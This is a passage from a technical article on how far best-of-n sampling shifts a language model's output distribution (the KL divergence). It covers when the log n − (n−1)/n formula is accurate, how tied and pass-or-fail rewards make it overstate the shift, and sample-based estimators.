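A rule can also depend on the whole group of candidates. It might prefer, among tied answers, the one that most of the candidates share. No fixed reward for individual responses reproduces such a rule, but the bound still holds. Write π′ for the resulting policy, and give each response the reward w(y) = π′(y)/π(y). Let π_w be the policy that best-of-n sampling produces with this new reward. For any threshold, π_w returns a response with w above the threshold whenever at least one of the n draws is such a response, and no rule can do so more often. The average of log w is therefore at least as high under π_w as under π′. Since log w is the log ratio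 of π′ to π,

KL(π′ ‖ π) = average of log w under π′ ≤ average of log w under π_w = KL(π_w ‖ π) − KL(π_w ‖ π′).

The last expression is at most KL(π_w ‖ π), which is at most log n − (n−1)/n. This argument doesn't use the original reward, so the formula bounds the divergence of any procedure that draws n independent responses and returns one of them.

### Averages over prompts

Everything so far concerns one prompt. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also analyzes a single prompt and notes that one can average over prompts at the end. The log n formula still holds as an upper bound after averaging because it gives the same number for every prompt. If the divergence is at most 3.17 nats for each prompt, the average is also at most 3.17 nats. Beirami and colleagues state this as a corollary for any distribution of prompts.

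Both policies answer the same prompts, so by the chain rule the divergence averaged over prompts equals the divergence between the two joint distributions of prompts and responses. Discarding the prompts and pooling the responses either reduces this divergence or leaves it unchanged, again by the data processing inequality.

The bound for averages takes its simple form because n is the same for every prompt. If a system draws more candidates for harder prompts, the bound becomes the average of the formula's values at each prompt's n. Using the average n in the formula doesn't always give a valid bound. With one candidate for half the prompts and three for the other half, the average of the formula is 0.216 nats. At the average n of 2, the formula gives only 0.193, which a model would exceed if its responses were all improbable enough.

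## Judging when the formula is close and when it overstates

The formula overstates the true divergence by the sum of the interval losses, so the error is large when outcomes near the top of the ranking are probable. An *outcome* here means a reward level, or a level of the finer reward if the procedure breaks ties by content.

For a given model, reward function and n, these steps show whether the formula is safe to use:

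1. Check that the reward function gives the same response the same score every time.
2. For a sample of prompts, draw n candidates each and count the pairs with equal rewards. The average gap is at most four times the average number of tied pairs per prompt. If that is negligible, use the formula.
3. If it isn't, see how many candidates usually share the winning reward. When it is five or more, the formula is typically too high by more than half a nat.
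4. If the reward is pass or fail, don't use the formula at all. The pass rate gives the exact divergence.

The first step matters because random scores rarely tie. A language model that grades responses at a high temperature may give the same text 71 points one time and 74 the next. The candidates would pass the second step, but the random part of the score doesn't favour any response over another, so the true divergence can be far below the formula's value.

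### Counting tied pairs

The collision probability C is the chance that two independent draws from the reference policy give the same outcome, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the outcomes. Beirami and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · C.

They express C using the Rényi entropy of order 2, which equals −log C. Their theorem assumes distinct rewards, but it also holds for tied rewards if C is computed over reward levels.

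A batch of n candidates contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair ties with probability C, so the expected number of tied pairs is n(n−1)·C/2. The bound is four times that number, which makes it easy to apply because we can count ties without knowing the probability of any response. It also holds for averages over prompts, because we can average both sides of the inequality.

Suppose a researcher draws 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts. Each prompt has 120 pairs of candidates, so there are 24,000 pairs in all. If 6 pairs tie, the average is 0.03 tied pairs per prompt, and the average gap is at most about 0.12 nats, compared with a formula value of 1.84. This estimate needs some margin for sampling error, because six is a small count and ties tend to come from the same few prompts. If 600 pairs tie, the bound is 12 nats, which is uninformative because the gap can never be larger than the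 formula value.

The check gets much stricter as n grows. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 nats at n = 64 requires that at most one batch in 40 contain a tied pair, assuming no batch contains more than one. A batch of 64 has 336 times as many pairs as a batch of 4, so a model can pass easily at n = 4 and fail at n = 64.

A count of tied rewards includes repeated texts, because identical texts receive identical rewards, but it also includes different texts that tie. Counting only repeated texts would make a pass-or-fail reward look harmless whenever the responses are long, because long responses rarely repeat even when their rewards tie.

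The theorem has a simpler version when no outcome has probability above δ. The collision probability is then at most δ, and the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. The condition that n²δ should be far below 1 comes from this bound.

### Why the guarantee is cautious

With 100 equally likely outcomes and n = 10, the collision probability is 0.01, so the guarantee allows a gap of up to 2 · 10 · 9 · 0.01 = 1.8 nats. That is more than the formula's entire value of 1.40 nats. The true gap is about 0.0004 nats, more than 4,000 times smaller than the guarantee.

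The proof by Beirami and colleagues loses precision when it bounds each interval loss. An interval loss is the probability that the winner falls in the interval, multiplied by a KL divergence, which is an average log ratio. The proof replaces this average with the largest log ratio anywhere in the interval. For an interval from a to b with a at least half of b, that largest log ratio is at most (n−1)(b−a)/b. The probability that the winner falls in the interval is at most n·bⁿ⁻¹·(b−a). The product is at most n(n−1)(b−a)², and a separate argument for wider intervals introduces the factor of 2. The squared widths sum to the collision probability.

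But in a narrow interval, positive and negative log ratios nearly cancel, so the average is far smaller than the maximum. A second-order expansion keeps the cancellation. Write d(v) for the density n·vⁿ⁻¹ and h for the width of the interval. Across such a short stretch, d is almost a straight line with slope d′, so its variance is about (d′h)²/12. The second derivative of t·log t is 1/t, so averaging the density first lowers the result by about half the variance divided by d. Multiplying by the width gives

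interval loss ≈ h³ · d′² / (24d).

The loss thus shrinks with the cube of the width, while the guarantee shrinks only with the square. For L equally likely outcomes, h is 1/L, and adding up the losses gives

gap ≈ (1/(24L²)) · ∫₀¹ d′²/d dv = n(n−1)² / (24(n−2)L²),

for n above 2. This is roughly n²/(24L²), which gives the 0.0004 for L = 100 and n = 10.

The formula can therefore be close even when there are many ties. With 64 equally likely outcomes and n = 64, a batch contains 31.5 tied pairs on average, so the guarantee only limits the gap to 126 nats, but the true gap is about 0.04 nats. Passing the tied-pairs check is good evidence that the formula is close, but failing it is little evidence that the formula is far off.

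### When the best outcome is likely

A lower bound on the gap can show that the formula really is too high. Let ε be the probability that a single draw gives the best outcome, and let q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ be the probability that best-of-n sampling returns it. This outcome occupies the interval from 1−ε to 1. Since no interval loss is negative, the gap is at least the loss of this one interval:

gap ≥ q·log(nε/q) + (n−1)(1−q)·log(1/(1−ε)) − ((n−1)/n)·q.

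When nε is large, q is almost 1 and the right-hand side is close to log(nε) − 1. Beirami and colleagues give only the leading term, log(nε), and conclude that the gap grows without limit.

The same result follows from the limit of the divergence. As n grows, the divergence rises towards log(1/ε) but never exceeds it. For large n, the formula is roughly log n − 1, and subtracting log(1/ε) leaves log(nε) − 1. The formula gives an impossible value whenever it exceeds log(1/ε). For example, if one response in 20 earns the top score, the divergence cannot exceed 3.0 nats for any n.

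For large n, the lower bound on the gap and an approximate upper bound both depend almost entirely on the product nε. The upper bound applies when no outcome is more probable than ε. With x = nε, it is log(x/(1−e⁻ˣ)) − 1 + x/(eˣ−1), and the gap comes close to it when all outcomes are equally likely.

| nε | Gap is at least, if the best outcome has probability ε | Gap is at most, if no outcome is likelier than ε |
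|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

Beirami and colleagues conclude from their bounds that the gap is small when n times the probability of the returned response is far below 1, and may be large when it is far above 1. The table supports a slightly looser condition. If all outcomes have probability 1/n or less, the formula is off by at most about 0.04 nats, and in most plots the error doesn't matter until nε reaches 2.

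The middle column depends only on the probability of the best outcome, while the right-hand column depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes. The formula can still be inaccurate when the best outcome is very unlikely if the second-best outcome is common.

### Coins, uniform alphabets and rare winners

Beirami and colleagues test the formula on small artificial models whose exact divergence they can compute. For a fair coin, where one of two equally likely outputs is better, the divergence at n = 4 is 0.459 nats and the formula gives 0.636. The better output accounts for 0.137 of the 0.177-nat gap, and the worse output accounts for the other 0.040. The lower bound includes only the better output's share. The upper guarantee is 12 nats, which is useless here.

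They then try uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outcomes. In each case the divergence follows the formula closely until n is about as large as the number of outcomes, then levels off. With 10 outcomes, the true value at n = 10 is 1.36 nats and the formula gives 1.40. At n = 100 the true value is 2.30, practically its ceiling of log 10, while the formula gives 3.62.

Uneven distributions can produce plateaus. In one example with five outcomes, the best has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally.

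| n | Chance of returning the best outcome | True divergence | Log n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 1.82 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 5.67 | 8.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 9.21 | 12.82 |

At n = 100, best-of-n sampling almost always returns the second-best outcome, which has a probability of about 1/4. The divergence levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats, because the only better outcome has a probability of about 1/10,000. Once n reaches the thousands, the best outcome starts to appear, and the divergence rises towards log 10,000.

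Another example has 200 outcomes, and the best three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The divergence flattens twice and starts to rise again around n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, when the samples become likely to include the next better outcome. No smooth function of n alone could match this curve.

The five-outcome example also shows why the third step of the procedure is to check the winning reward in actual batches. At n = 100, nε for the best outcome is 0.01, so the lower bound is practically zero, yet the formula is 2.2 nats too high. The best outcome has little effect until n is large enough that a batch is likely to include it. A researcher who didn't know about that outcome would see around 25 of the 100 candidates sharing the batch's top reward and would rightly distrust the formula.

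Short factual answers behave much like these toy models. Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B for the capital of France and used the response's log-likelihood as the reward. The formula was already loose at around n = 20. This reward is a hard test for the formula because it ranks the model's most probable response highest.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Researchers call the pass-or-fail rewards of an automatic checker *verifiable*. Let p be the probability that one response to a given prompt passes, and let q = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ be the probability that at least one of n does. With content-blind tie-breaking, the exact divergence is again the one between the two reward levels:

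KL(πₙ ‖ π) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)).

With p = 0.2 and n = 16, q is 0.972 and the divergence is 1.44 nats. The formula gives 1.84.

As n grows, q approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/p), which is 1.61 for p = 0.2. In the limit, best-of-n sampling always returns a passing response, and the passing responses keep their relative probabilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised training does, proves that this is the closest a policy can get to the original while always passing. The divergence of any policy that always passes is log(1/p) plus its divergence from the original model's distribution over passing responses. The second term is zero only if the passing responses keep their relative probabilities.

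Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the same distribution as a training target for a model that writes formal proofs. They show that the optimal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also approaches this distribution as the penalty weight goes to zero. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with this penalty both keep the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards. So with only two reward levels, for any n, some penalty weight gives exactly the best-of-n policy. That weight depends on the prompt. For n = 16, it is 0.20 when p = 0.2 and 0.09 when p = 0.5.

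Even when long responses are each improbable, the formula is accurate only if the reward gives them different scores. A model might write 64 solutions of 2,000 words each, with no two alike, and the formula could still be several times too high, because the checker gives every passing solution the same score.

For n = 64, where the formula gives 3.17 nats, the exact values are:

| Pass rate p | Chance q of a pass among 64 | Divergence | Ceiling log(1/p) |
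|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.962 | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.474 | 1.50 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.20 | 6.91 |

The divergence is small for easy prompts, because there are few failing responses to exclude. It is also small for very hard prompts, because usually all the candidates fail and best-of-n returns an ordinary failing response. When np is far below 1, where p is the pass rate, the divergence is approximately np times the formula's value. At n = 64, the divergence peaks at about 2.7 nats, near a pass rate of 4.5%, so the formula overstates it by at least 0.4 nats at every pass rate.

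Here p is the probability that a solution satisfies the checker, which can differ from the probability that it is right. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They rejected 28% of the accepted solutions on problems where a correct-looking solution appeared within two attempts, and 49% on problems that took five to eight attempts. The divergence is the same whether or not the accepted solutions are correct.

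The same paper derives a lower bound that seems to conflict with the ceiling. By the data processing inequality, any policy that passes with probability η must diverge from the original by at least η·log(η/p) + (1−η)·log((1−η)/(1−p)). Best-of-n sampling meets this minimum exactly, with η = q. Rao and colleagues set p to 1/N, where N is the number of candidates, and find that the bound grows like η·log N. They conclude that large N forces a large shift when a model trains on the selected responses.

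The growth comes from using harder prompts. Rao and colleagues consider problems that yield their first passing solution only when the budget reaches N, and these problems get harder as N increases. On any one problem, p is fixed, and the divergence of best-of-n sampling approaches log(1/p) as n grows. Even with p = 1/64 and n = 64, the divergence is only about 2.0 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

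A model trained with the same checker can move further than best-of-n sampling does at the same pass rate. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence into three parts, for changes in the pass rate, changes among correct responses and changes among incorrect ones. The paper takes the two policies in the opposite order, but the chain rule splits KL(πₙ ‖ π) in the same way. The last two parts are zero for best-of-n sampling with content-blind tie-breaking. Training usually makes at least one of them positive, for example when it makes the model favour one style of correct solution.

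### Averaging over uneven prompts

The pass-or-fail formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose half the prompts in a test set have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.01. At n = 64 the divergences are 0.11 and 1.50 nats, so the average is 0.80. The log n − (n−1)/n formula gives 3.17 for every prompt, which is almost four times the actual average.

Real test sets are often this uneven. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines models that make many attempts at each problem. On a single problem with pass rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averaged over a benchmark, however, success often improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a small share of the problems have extremely low pass rates. The paper reports this pattern for Pythia models, a family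 of open language models, on 128 mathematics problems, and for several leading models on prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Llama 3 8B lacked the tail of very resistant prompts, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

With such a tail, the average divergence can keep rising long after most prompts have reached their ceilings. It never follows the log n formula, though, because the divergence has stopped rising on the easy prompts and has barely begun to rise on the hardest ones.

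Published pass rates can be enough to bound the average divergence. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on five mathematics benchmarks. A single attempt succeeds 19.24% of the time on average, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 62.68% of the time. If every problem had a pass rate of 19.24%, the second figure would be 99.9%, so pass rates must vary widely across problems.

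Suppose someone ran best-of-32 sampling on these problems with the benchmark's own checker. Pooling all the problems into one pass-or-fail comparison can't increase the divergence, so the average divergence is at least that between pass rates of 0.6268 and 0.1924, which is 0.45 nats. One can check numerically that at n = 32 the divergence on a single problem is at most 2.6 times the increase in its pass rate, q − p. The average increase is 0.434, so the average divergence is at most about 1.13 nats. The log n − (n−1)/n formula gives 2.50 nats. Even the exact pass-or-fail formula exceeds the upper limit if it uses the average pass rate, p = 0.1924, which gives 1.64 nats. Narrowing the range further requires estimates for individual problems.

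### Scores from language-model judges

Language models that grade responses on a numerical scale fall between pass-or-fail checkers and reward models with finely graded scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values. About 67% of pairs received equal scores, and at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts.

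The four responses came from different models and instructions, so the experiment isn't best-of-4 sampling from a single reference policy. But the tie rate gives an idea of what to expect. Six pairs with a 67% chance of a tie make about four tied pairs per prompt, so the guarantee allows a gap of 16 nats when the formula itself gives only 0.64. If one policy had produced all the responses, this tie rate would also mean that the commonest score for a prompt covered, on average, at least two-thirds of the responses. (The largest probability in a distribution is never smaller than the collision probability.)

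Landesberg also tried adjusting judges' scores for response length, which breaks many of the ties. Averaged over five judges, this recovered 2.6 percentage points more of the improvement of perfect selection over random choice. But when two responses had different scores, the adjusted scores agreed with the reference ranking 3.7 points less often. Breaking ties by length brings the true divergence closer to the formula, but much of the added divergence may have little to do with quality.

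The number of ties also depends on how researchers turn the judge's output into a score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of turning a judge's probabilities for the possible scores into one number. Taking the most probable score produces many ties, while averaging all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives a continuous value. Moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale also drastically reduces ties for most of the methods that return a whole number, but not for taking the most probable score. The number of points on the scale is therefore a poor guide to how often rewards tie. Landesberg's judge, for example, had 101 values available and used about a fifth of them.

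## Estimating the true divergence from samples

When ties make the log n formula unreliable, samples can give a better estimate of the divergence. The right method depends on what the user can observe.

| What the user can observe | What to compute |
|---|---|
| The pass rate on each prompt, for a pass-or-fail reward | The exact two-level divergence |
| The returned response's probability under the reference policy, when different texts rarely tie | The average of dₙ, an estimator based on that probability |
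| Rewards that often tie across different texts | The average of dₙ with the probability of the winning reward level, estimated from extra samples |
| Rewards that never tie, even in a large sample | The log n formula |

### Treating the best outcome exactly

Beirami and colleagues derive dₙ by separating the best outcome from the rest. If a single draw gives the best outcome with probability ε, best-of-n sampling returns it with probability q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. The best outcome then contributes exactly q·log(q/ε) to the divergence.

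The other outcomes fill the line from 0 to 1−ε. Their exact contributions depend on how they divide it up, which the user doesn't know. The estimator treats them as continuous, so it replaces their contributions with the integral of n·vⁿ⁻¹·log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1−ε. Integration by parts gives

dₙ(ε) = q·log(q/ε) + (1−ε)ⁿ · ( log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ).

For the fair coin at n = 4, ε is 1/2 and q is 15/16. The first term is 0.589 and the second is −0.090, so dₙ is 0.499 nats. The true divergence is 0.459 nats, and the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 0.636.

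The quantity dₙ(ε) is the log n formula minus the interval loss of the best outcome, gₙ(1−ε, 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that dₙ(ε) never exceeds the log n formula for any ε, since no interval loss is negative. They also prove that when ε is the best outcome's probability, dₙ(ε) is an upper bound on the true divergence, because it leaves out only the losses of the other outcomes.

Those other losses can't be large if the best outcome's probability, ε, is high. They are greatest when a single outcome fills the whole line from 0 to 1−ε, and they then equal (1−ε)ⁿ times the log n formula. The true divergence therefore lies between dₙ(ε) and dₙ(ε) minus that amount. For the coin, the amount is 0.636/16, or 0.040, which is the entire error. Once nε reaches 5, dₙ(ε) is too high by less than 1% of the formula's value.

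### Using the returned response instead

A user seldom knows the best possible response or its probability, but does see the response that best-of-n sampling returned. The practical estimator evaluates dₙ at that response's probability and averages the result over many runs.

This is often better than knowing the best outcome. In the earlier example with five outcomes, the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, dₙ(0.0001) is 3.62 nats, the same as the log n formula to two decimals. But 99% of runs return an outcome with a probability of about 1/4, for which dₙ is 1.39 nats. The average over runs is 1.409 nats, and the true divergence is 1.408.

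Beirami and colleagues also consider a simpler estimator, log(q/ε), where ε is again the probability of the returned response and q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ is the probability that at least one of the n draws produces it. A response must be drawn to be returned, so the ratio πₙ(y)/π(y) is at most q/ε, which refines the earlier bound of n. The average of log(q/ε) over returned responses is therefore an upper bound on the divergence.

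The simpler estimator works well when nε is large, because both it and dₙ then approach log(1/ε). When nε is small, q is nearly nε, so log(q/ε) is nearly log n, which is too high by (n−1)/n. For large n, the simpler estimator is more accurate than the log n − (n−1)/n formula only when nε exceeds about 2.5. It is therefore a poor default for open-ended text, where the formula is already accurate and the estimator would be almost one nat too high.

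### The conjecture about the average

Beirami and colleagues prove that dₙ, evaluated at the best outcome's probability, is an upper bound on the divergence, and they conjecture that the average of dₙ over returned responses is too. They report that the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared in print since, but the conjecture is true and follows from the interval losses.

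If an outcome y with probability ε occupies the interval from a to b, its interval loss is πₙ(y)·K. Here K is the KL divergence between the distributions of the largest of n uniform numbers and of a single uniform number, each conditional on falling within the interval. Multiplying a and b by the same factor leaves K unchanged, so K depends only on the ratio a/b.

K falls as a/b rises. To see why, let t measure position within the interval, from 0 at a to 1 at b. A single number has constant density in t, while the largest of n has a density proportional to (1 + ct)ⁿ⁻¹, where c = (b−a)/a. The derivative of K with respect to c is (n−1)² times the covariance, under the second density, of log(1 + ct) and t/(1 + ct). Both of these increase with t, so their covariance is positive and K grows with c. A higher a/b means a lower c, and so a lower K. (An interval that starts at 0 is the limiting case,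 with the highest K.)

Since b is at most 1, the ratio a/b = 1 − ε/b is at most 1 − ε. K is therefore at least as large as it would be for an interval of the same width at the very top of the line, from 1−ε to 1. There its value is gₙ(1−ε, 1)/q, which is at least gₙ(1−ε, 1). So

interval loss of y ≥ πₙ(y) · gₙ(1−ε, 1).

Summing these inequalities gives the gap on the left and the average of gₙ(1−ε, 1) over returned responses on the right. On average, dₙ falls below the log n formula by this right-hand amount, so the true divergence is at most the average of dₙ.

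The last step of the argument replaced gₙ/q with the smaller gₙ. Keeping the division by q gives a slightly sharper estimator,

log(q/ε) − (n−1) · ((1−q)/q) · log(1/(1−ε)),

whose average is also an upper bound and never exceeds the average of dₙ. It is the simpler estimator minus a correction, and the correction approaches (n−1)/n when nε is small, which is exactly the amount by which the simpler estimator was too high.

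For the three-response model with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best, the values at n = 4 are:

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| True divergence | 0.445 |
| Average of the sharper estimator | 0.490 |
| Average of dₙ | 0.494 |
| dₙ at the best response's probability | 0.635 |
| Log n formula | 0.636 |
| Average of the simpler estimator | 0.747 |

Here too, averaging over the returned responses is much better than using only the best one, because most of the gap comes from the middle response.

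### Getting the probability right

ε has to be computed from the token probabilities used to sample the candidates, after applying the reference policy's temperature and any truncation of unlikely tokens. If the candidates were sampled at temperature 0.7, log-probabilities computed at temperature 1 give the wrong ε, usually too low for the most likely responses, the ones that matter here.

Underestimating ε is safe because it makes dₙ too high, so the average of dₙ remains an upper bound. As ε rises, both q and K rise, which raises the interval loss at the top of the line and lowers dₙ. A smaller problem is that several token sequences can spell the same text. Each sequence is less probable than the text, so using the probability of one sequence can likewise only raise the estimate.

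### Tests on Gemma 2

Beirami and colleagues tested dₙ on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B at temperature 1, using four prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The prompts asked the model to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question, name the capital of France, say what a computer motherboard does, and give three tips for staying healthy.

The experiments used two rewards. The first was the log-likelihood of the response under the reference model. On two of the four prompts, including the one about France, the model's answers varied little and the best response was likely. On those prompts, the estimator was considerably better than the log n formula, even when n was about 20. The second reward was the negative of the response's length, so shorter answers scored higher, and the results were similar.

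These tests show where the estimator can help, but not how often it does. Beirami and colleagues describe the four prompts as cherry-picked. The log-likelihood reward is a hard test for the log n formula but an easy one for dₙ, which is most accurate when the best response is likely.

The standard of comparison is another limitation. For the low-entropy prompts, they report that the average of dₙ was very close to dₙ at the best response's probability, which they bounded using 100 samples. Both figures are upper bounds, so their agreement alone doesn't prove that either is close to the true divergence. For an answer as predictable as "Paris", though, nε is large and the error can only be a small fraction of the formula's value.

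The length reward violates the assumption that every response has a different reward, since many texts have the same length. If the procedure breaks ties without regard to content, the estimate needs the total probability of all responses with the winning length. Using the probability of a single text still gives an upper bound, but a looser one than necessary.

A second set of prompts asked for translations into German and French. Two used the sentence "I want to buy bread", and the other two used the paper's abstract. The short sentence has only a few likely translations. If the model produced the top-ranked one half the time, dₙ at n = 20 would be 0.69 nats, while the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 2.05. Any particular translation of the whole abstract is so improbable that dₙ and the formula should agree.

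### Long responses and tied rewards

When nε is small, dₙ falls below the log n formula by about (nε)³/24, which is negligible for long responses. For example, if a model writes 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 each, the whole response has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁷, so nε is tiny for any feasible n. The estimator then gives practically the same value as the log n formula.

This is the right answer if every response has its own reward. If many responses share a reward, the probability of the individual response is the wrong input to the estimator. Consider a checker that passes 20% of a model's long solutions, with n = 16. The probability of the returned text is practically zero, so dₙ gives 1.84 nats, the same as log n − (n−1)/n. With the probability of passing, 0.2, dₙ gives 1.49 nats, close to the true divergence of 1.44 nats.

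The remaining error comes from treating the failing solutions as if they had many different rewards. Averaging dₙ over returned responses reduces this error. In about 3% of batches no solution passes, so the winning level is the failing one, which has a probability of 0.8 and a dₙ of 0.22. The average is then 1.46 nats. The pass rate already gives the exact value here, so the level version of dₙ is more useful for rewards with perhaps ten or twenty distinct scores, such as those from a language-model judge.

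The model's token probabilities don't give the probability of a reward level, because a level can contain any number of texts. The user has to estimate it by drawing extra responses from the reference policy, scoring them and counting how many tie with the winner. The share of tied candidates in the winning batch is biased upwards because it always counts the winner. For example, a one-in-a-million response that wins a batch of 16 would appear to have a probability of 1/16.

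### How many runs the average needs

The value of dₙ can differ greatly between runs. In the five-outcome example at n = 10,000, it is 8.18 nats in the 63% of runs where the best outcome is selected and 1.39 nats in the rest. The average is 5.68 nats, close to the true 5.67, but no single run comes near it, and the standard deviation is 3.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues plot this spread using *tilted* averages, which average the exponential of dₙ or −dₙ over runs and convert back with a logarithm. This gives more weight to high or low values, respectively. In this example, the tilted averages are 7.7 and 2.4 nats.

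Averaging over a number of independent runs of order (log n)²/δ² guarantees a standard deviation of δ, because the standard deviation of one value is at most log n and averaging M values divides it by √M. Beirami and colleagues state the bound for one value correctly but wrongly conclude that a number of runs of order log n · log(1/δ) is enough. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many runs, whereas their expression would only double the number. Logarithms of 1/δ usually appear in a different guarantee, where δ is the probability that the average misses by more than some fixed amount.

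The range of dₙ gives a more precise figure. Every value lies between 0 and the log n formula, and the standard deviation of a bounded quantity is at most half the width of its range. For n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, so the standard deviation is at most 1.59. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to 0.1 nats can therefore take (1.59/0.1)², or about 250 runs, which is 16,000 responses. With 10 runs, roughly the number the paper's expression gives if its hidden constant is 1, the standard deviation could still be as high as 0.5 nats.

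The worst case requires the values of dₙ to be split evenly between 0 and the maximum, which is rare. If R is the value of the formula and m is the average of dₙ, the standard deviation is at most √(m(R−m)). With an average of 3.0 nats at n = 64, the standard deviation is at most 0.72 nats, and about 52 runs are enough. For long responses with distinct rewards, all values are practically equal and one run is enough.

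The runs can use different prompts. To estimate the divergence averaged over prompts, a researcher can run best-of-64 sampling once on each of 250 randomly chosen prompts, and the same bound applies. More runs reduce the random error but not the amount by which the average of dₙ exceeds the true divergence.

A user can also get more out of the same responses. Suppose there are N responses to a prompt, sorted from lowest reward to highest. Instead of splitting them into N/n separate batches, one can average over every possible subset of n. The response in position i is the best of a subset when the other n−1 members come from the i−1 responses below it. It therefore wins in a share of subsets equal to

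(i−1 choose n−1) / (N choose n).

Averaging dₙ with these shares as weights gives the same expected value as using separate batches, with a variance that is no higher. Beirami and colleagues similarly note that the M·n responses behind M runs should support a better estimate through *bootstrapping*, or resampling from data already collected.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, tested bootstrapping for a related purpose, which was to find the final answer that best-of-n sampling is most likely to return on problems such as multiple-choice questions. Their method draws many batches of m responses, with replacement, from a pool of N and records the winner of each. With m = 8, it estimated the distribution of winning answers more accurately than separate batches did at every pool size they tried.

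Drawing with replacement fails when m is close to N. The pool's highest-scoring response is selected from every batch that contains it, and a batch of N contains it with probability about 0.632. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the method therefore gives that response at least this probability, even if a fresh pool would rarely contain it. They prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true one if m grows with N but m/N goes to zero.

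### Estimating ranks from extra samples

If the reference probabilities aren't available, the rewards alone can still give some information about the divergence. One can draw k extra responses from the reference policy and estimate the winner's rank, F(y), as the share of them that score no higher than the winner. Sessa and colleagues call this simple method very effective. In their summarisation experiments, they used 16 extra samples per prompt during training and 32 during evaluation, where they estimated the divergence between the trained model and the best-of-n policy.

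*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses ranks as training rewards, gives the variance of the estimated rank as F(1−F)/k. The error is smallest near the top, where F is close to 1. But without ties, the log ratio is log n + (n−1)·log F(y), so the factor n−1 magnifies any error in log F. With k = 32, one response more or fewer above the winner can change the estimated log ratio by half a nat at n = 16 and by 2 nats at n = 64. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason for training in stages with a small n.

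The extra samples are often too few to distinguish between good winners. The best of n responses outscores all k extra ones with probability n/(n+k), which is two-thirds for n = 64 and k = 32. In that case, the estimated rank is 1 and the estimated log ratio is log n, its maximum. Other winners get estimates that are too low, and the errors nearly cancel in the average. With continuous rewards, the average for n = 64 and k = 32 is about 0.016 nats too low.

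That cancellation depends on drawing the k responses separately. If the user ranks the winner within its own batch, the estimated rank is always 1. The estimated divergence is then log n for every prompt, which is too high by (n−1)/n.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* estimates a slightly different rank, the probability that a reference response scores strictly lower. The paper notes that the logarithm of this estimate is biased downwards, by Jensen's inequality, and that the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. If no extra sample scores lower, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. This can easily happen for an ordinary response, but almost never for the winner of a large batch.

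To find out how many samples were enough, the paper used a small model that writes film reviews and a reward for positive sentiment. For 5,000 prompts, it compared rank estimates from smaller samples with those from 600 samples, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest difference between two estimated distributions. The difference was significant for 6.14% of prompts with 5 samples, 1.14% with 100, and none with 250.

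This is reassuring for training, where the paper found that even 32 samples gave competitive results at n = 10, but it is weak evidence about the top ranks. With independent samples of 250 and 600, the test detects only rank differences of about 0.1 or more at the usual 5% level. At n = 100, a change in rank from 0.98 to 0.99 is enough to change the log ratio by one nat.

A method from Beirami and colleagues removes the bias entirely, although they devised it for a procedure that samples until a response passes a threshold. The method draws reference responses until one scores no higher than the winner, y, and counts the draws, T. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1), which is zero when T = 1, averages exactly −log F(y). Subtracting n−1 times this sum from log n gives an unbiased estimate of the log ratio when rewards don't tie.

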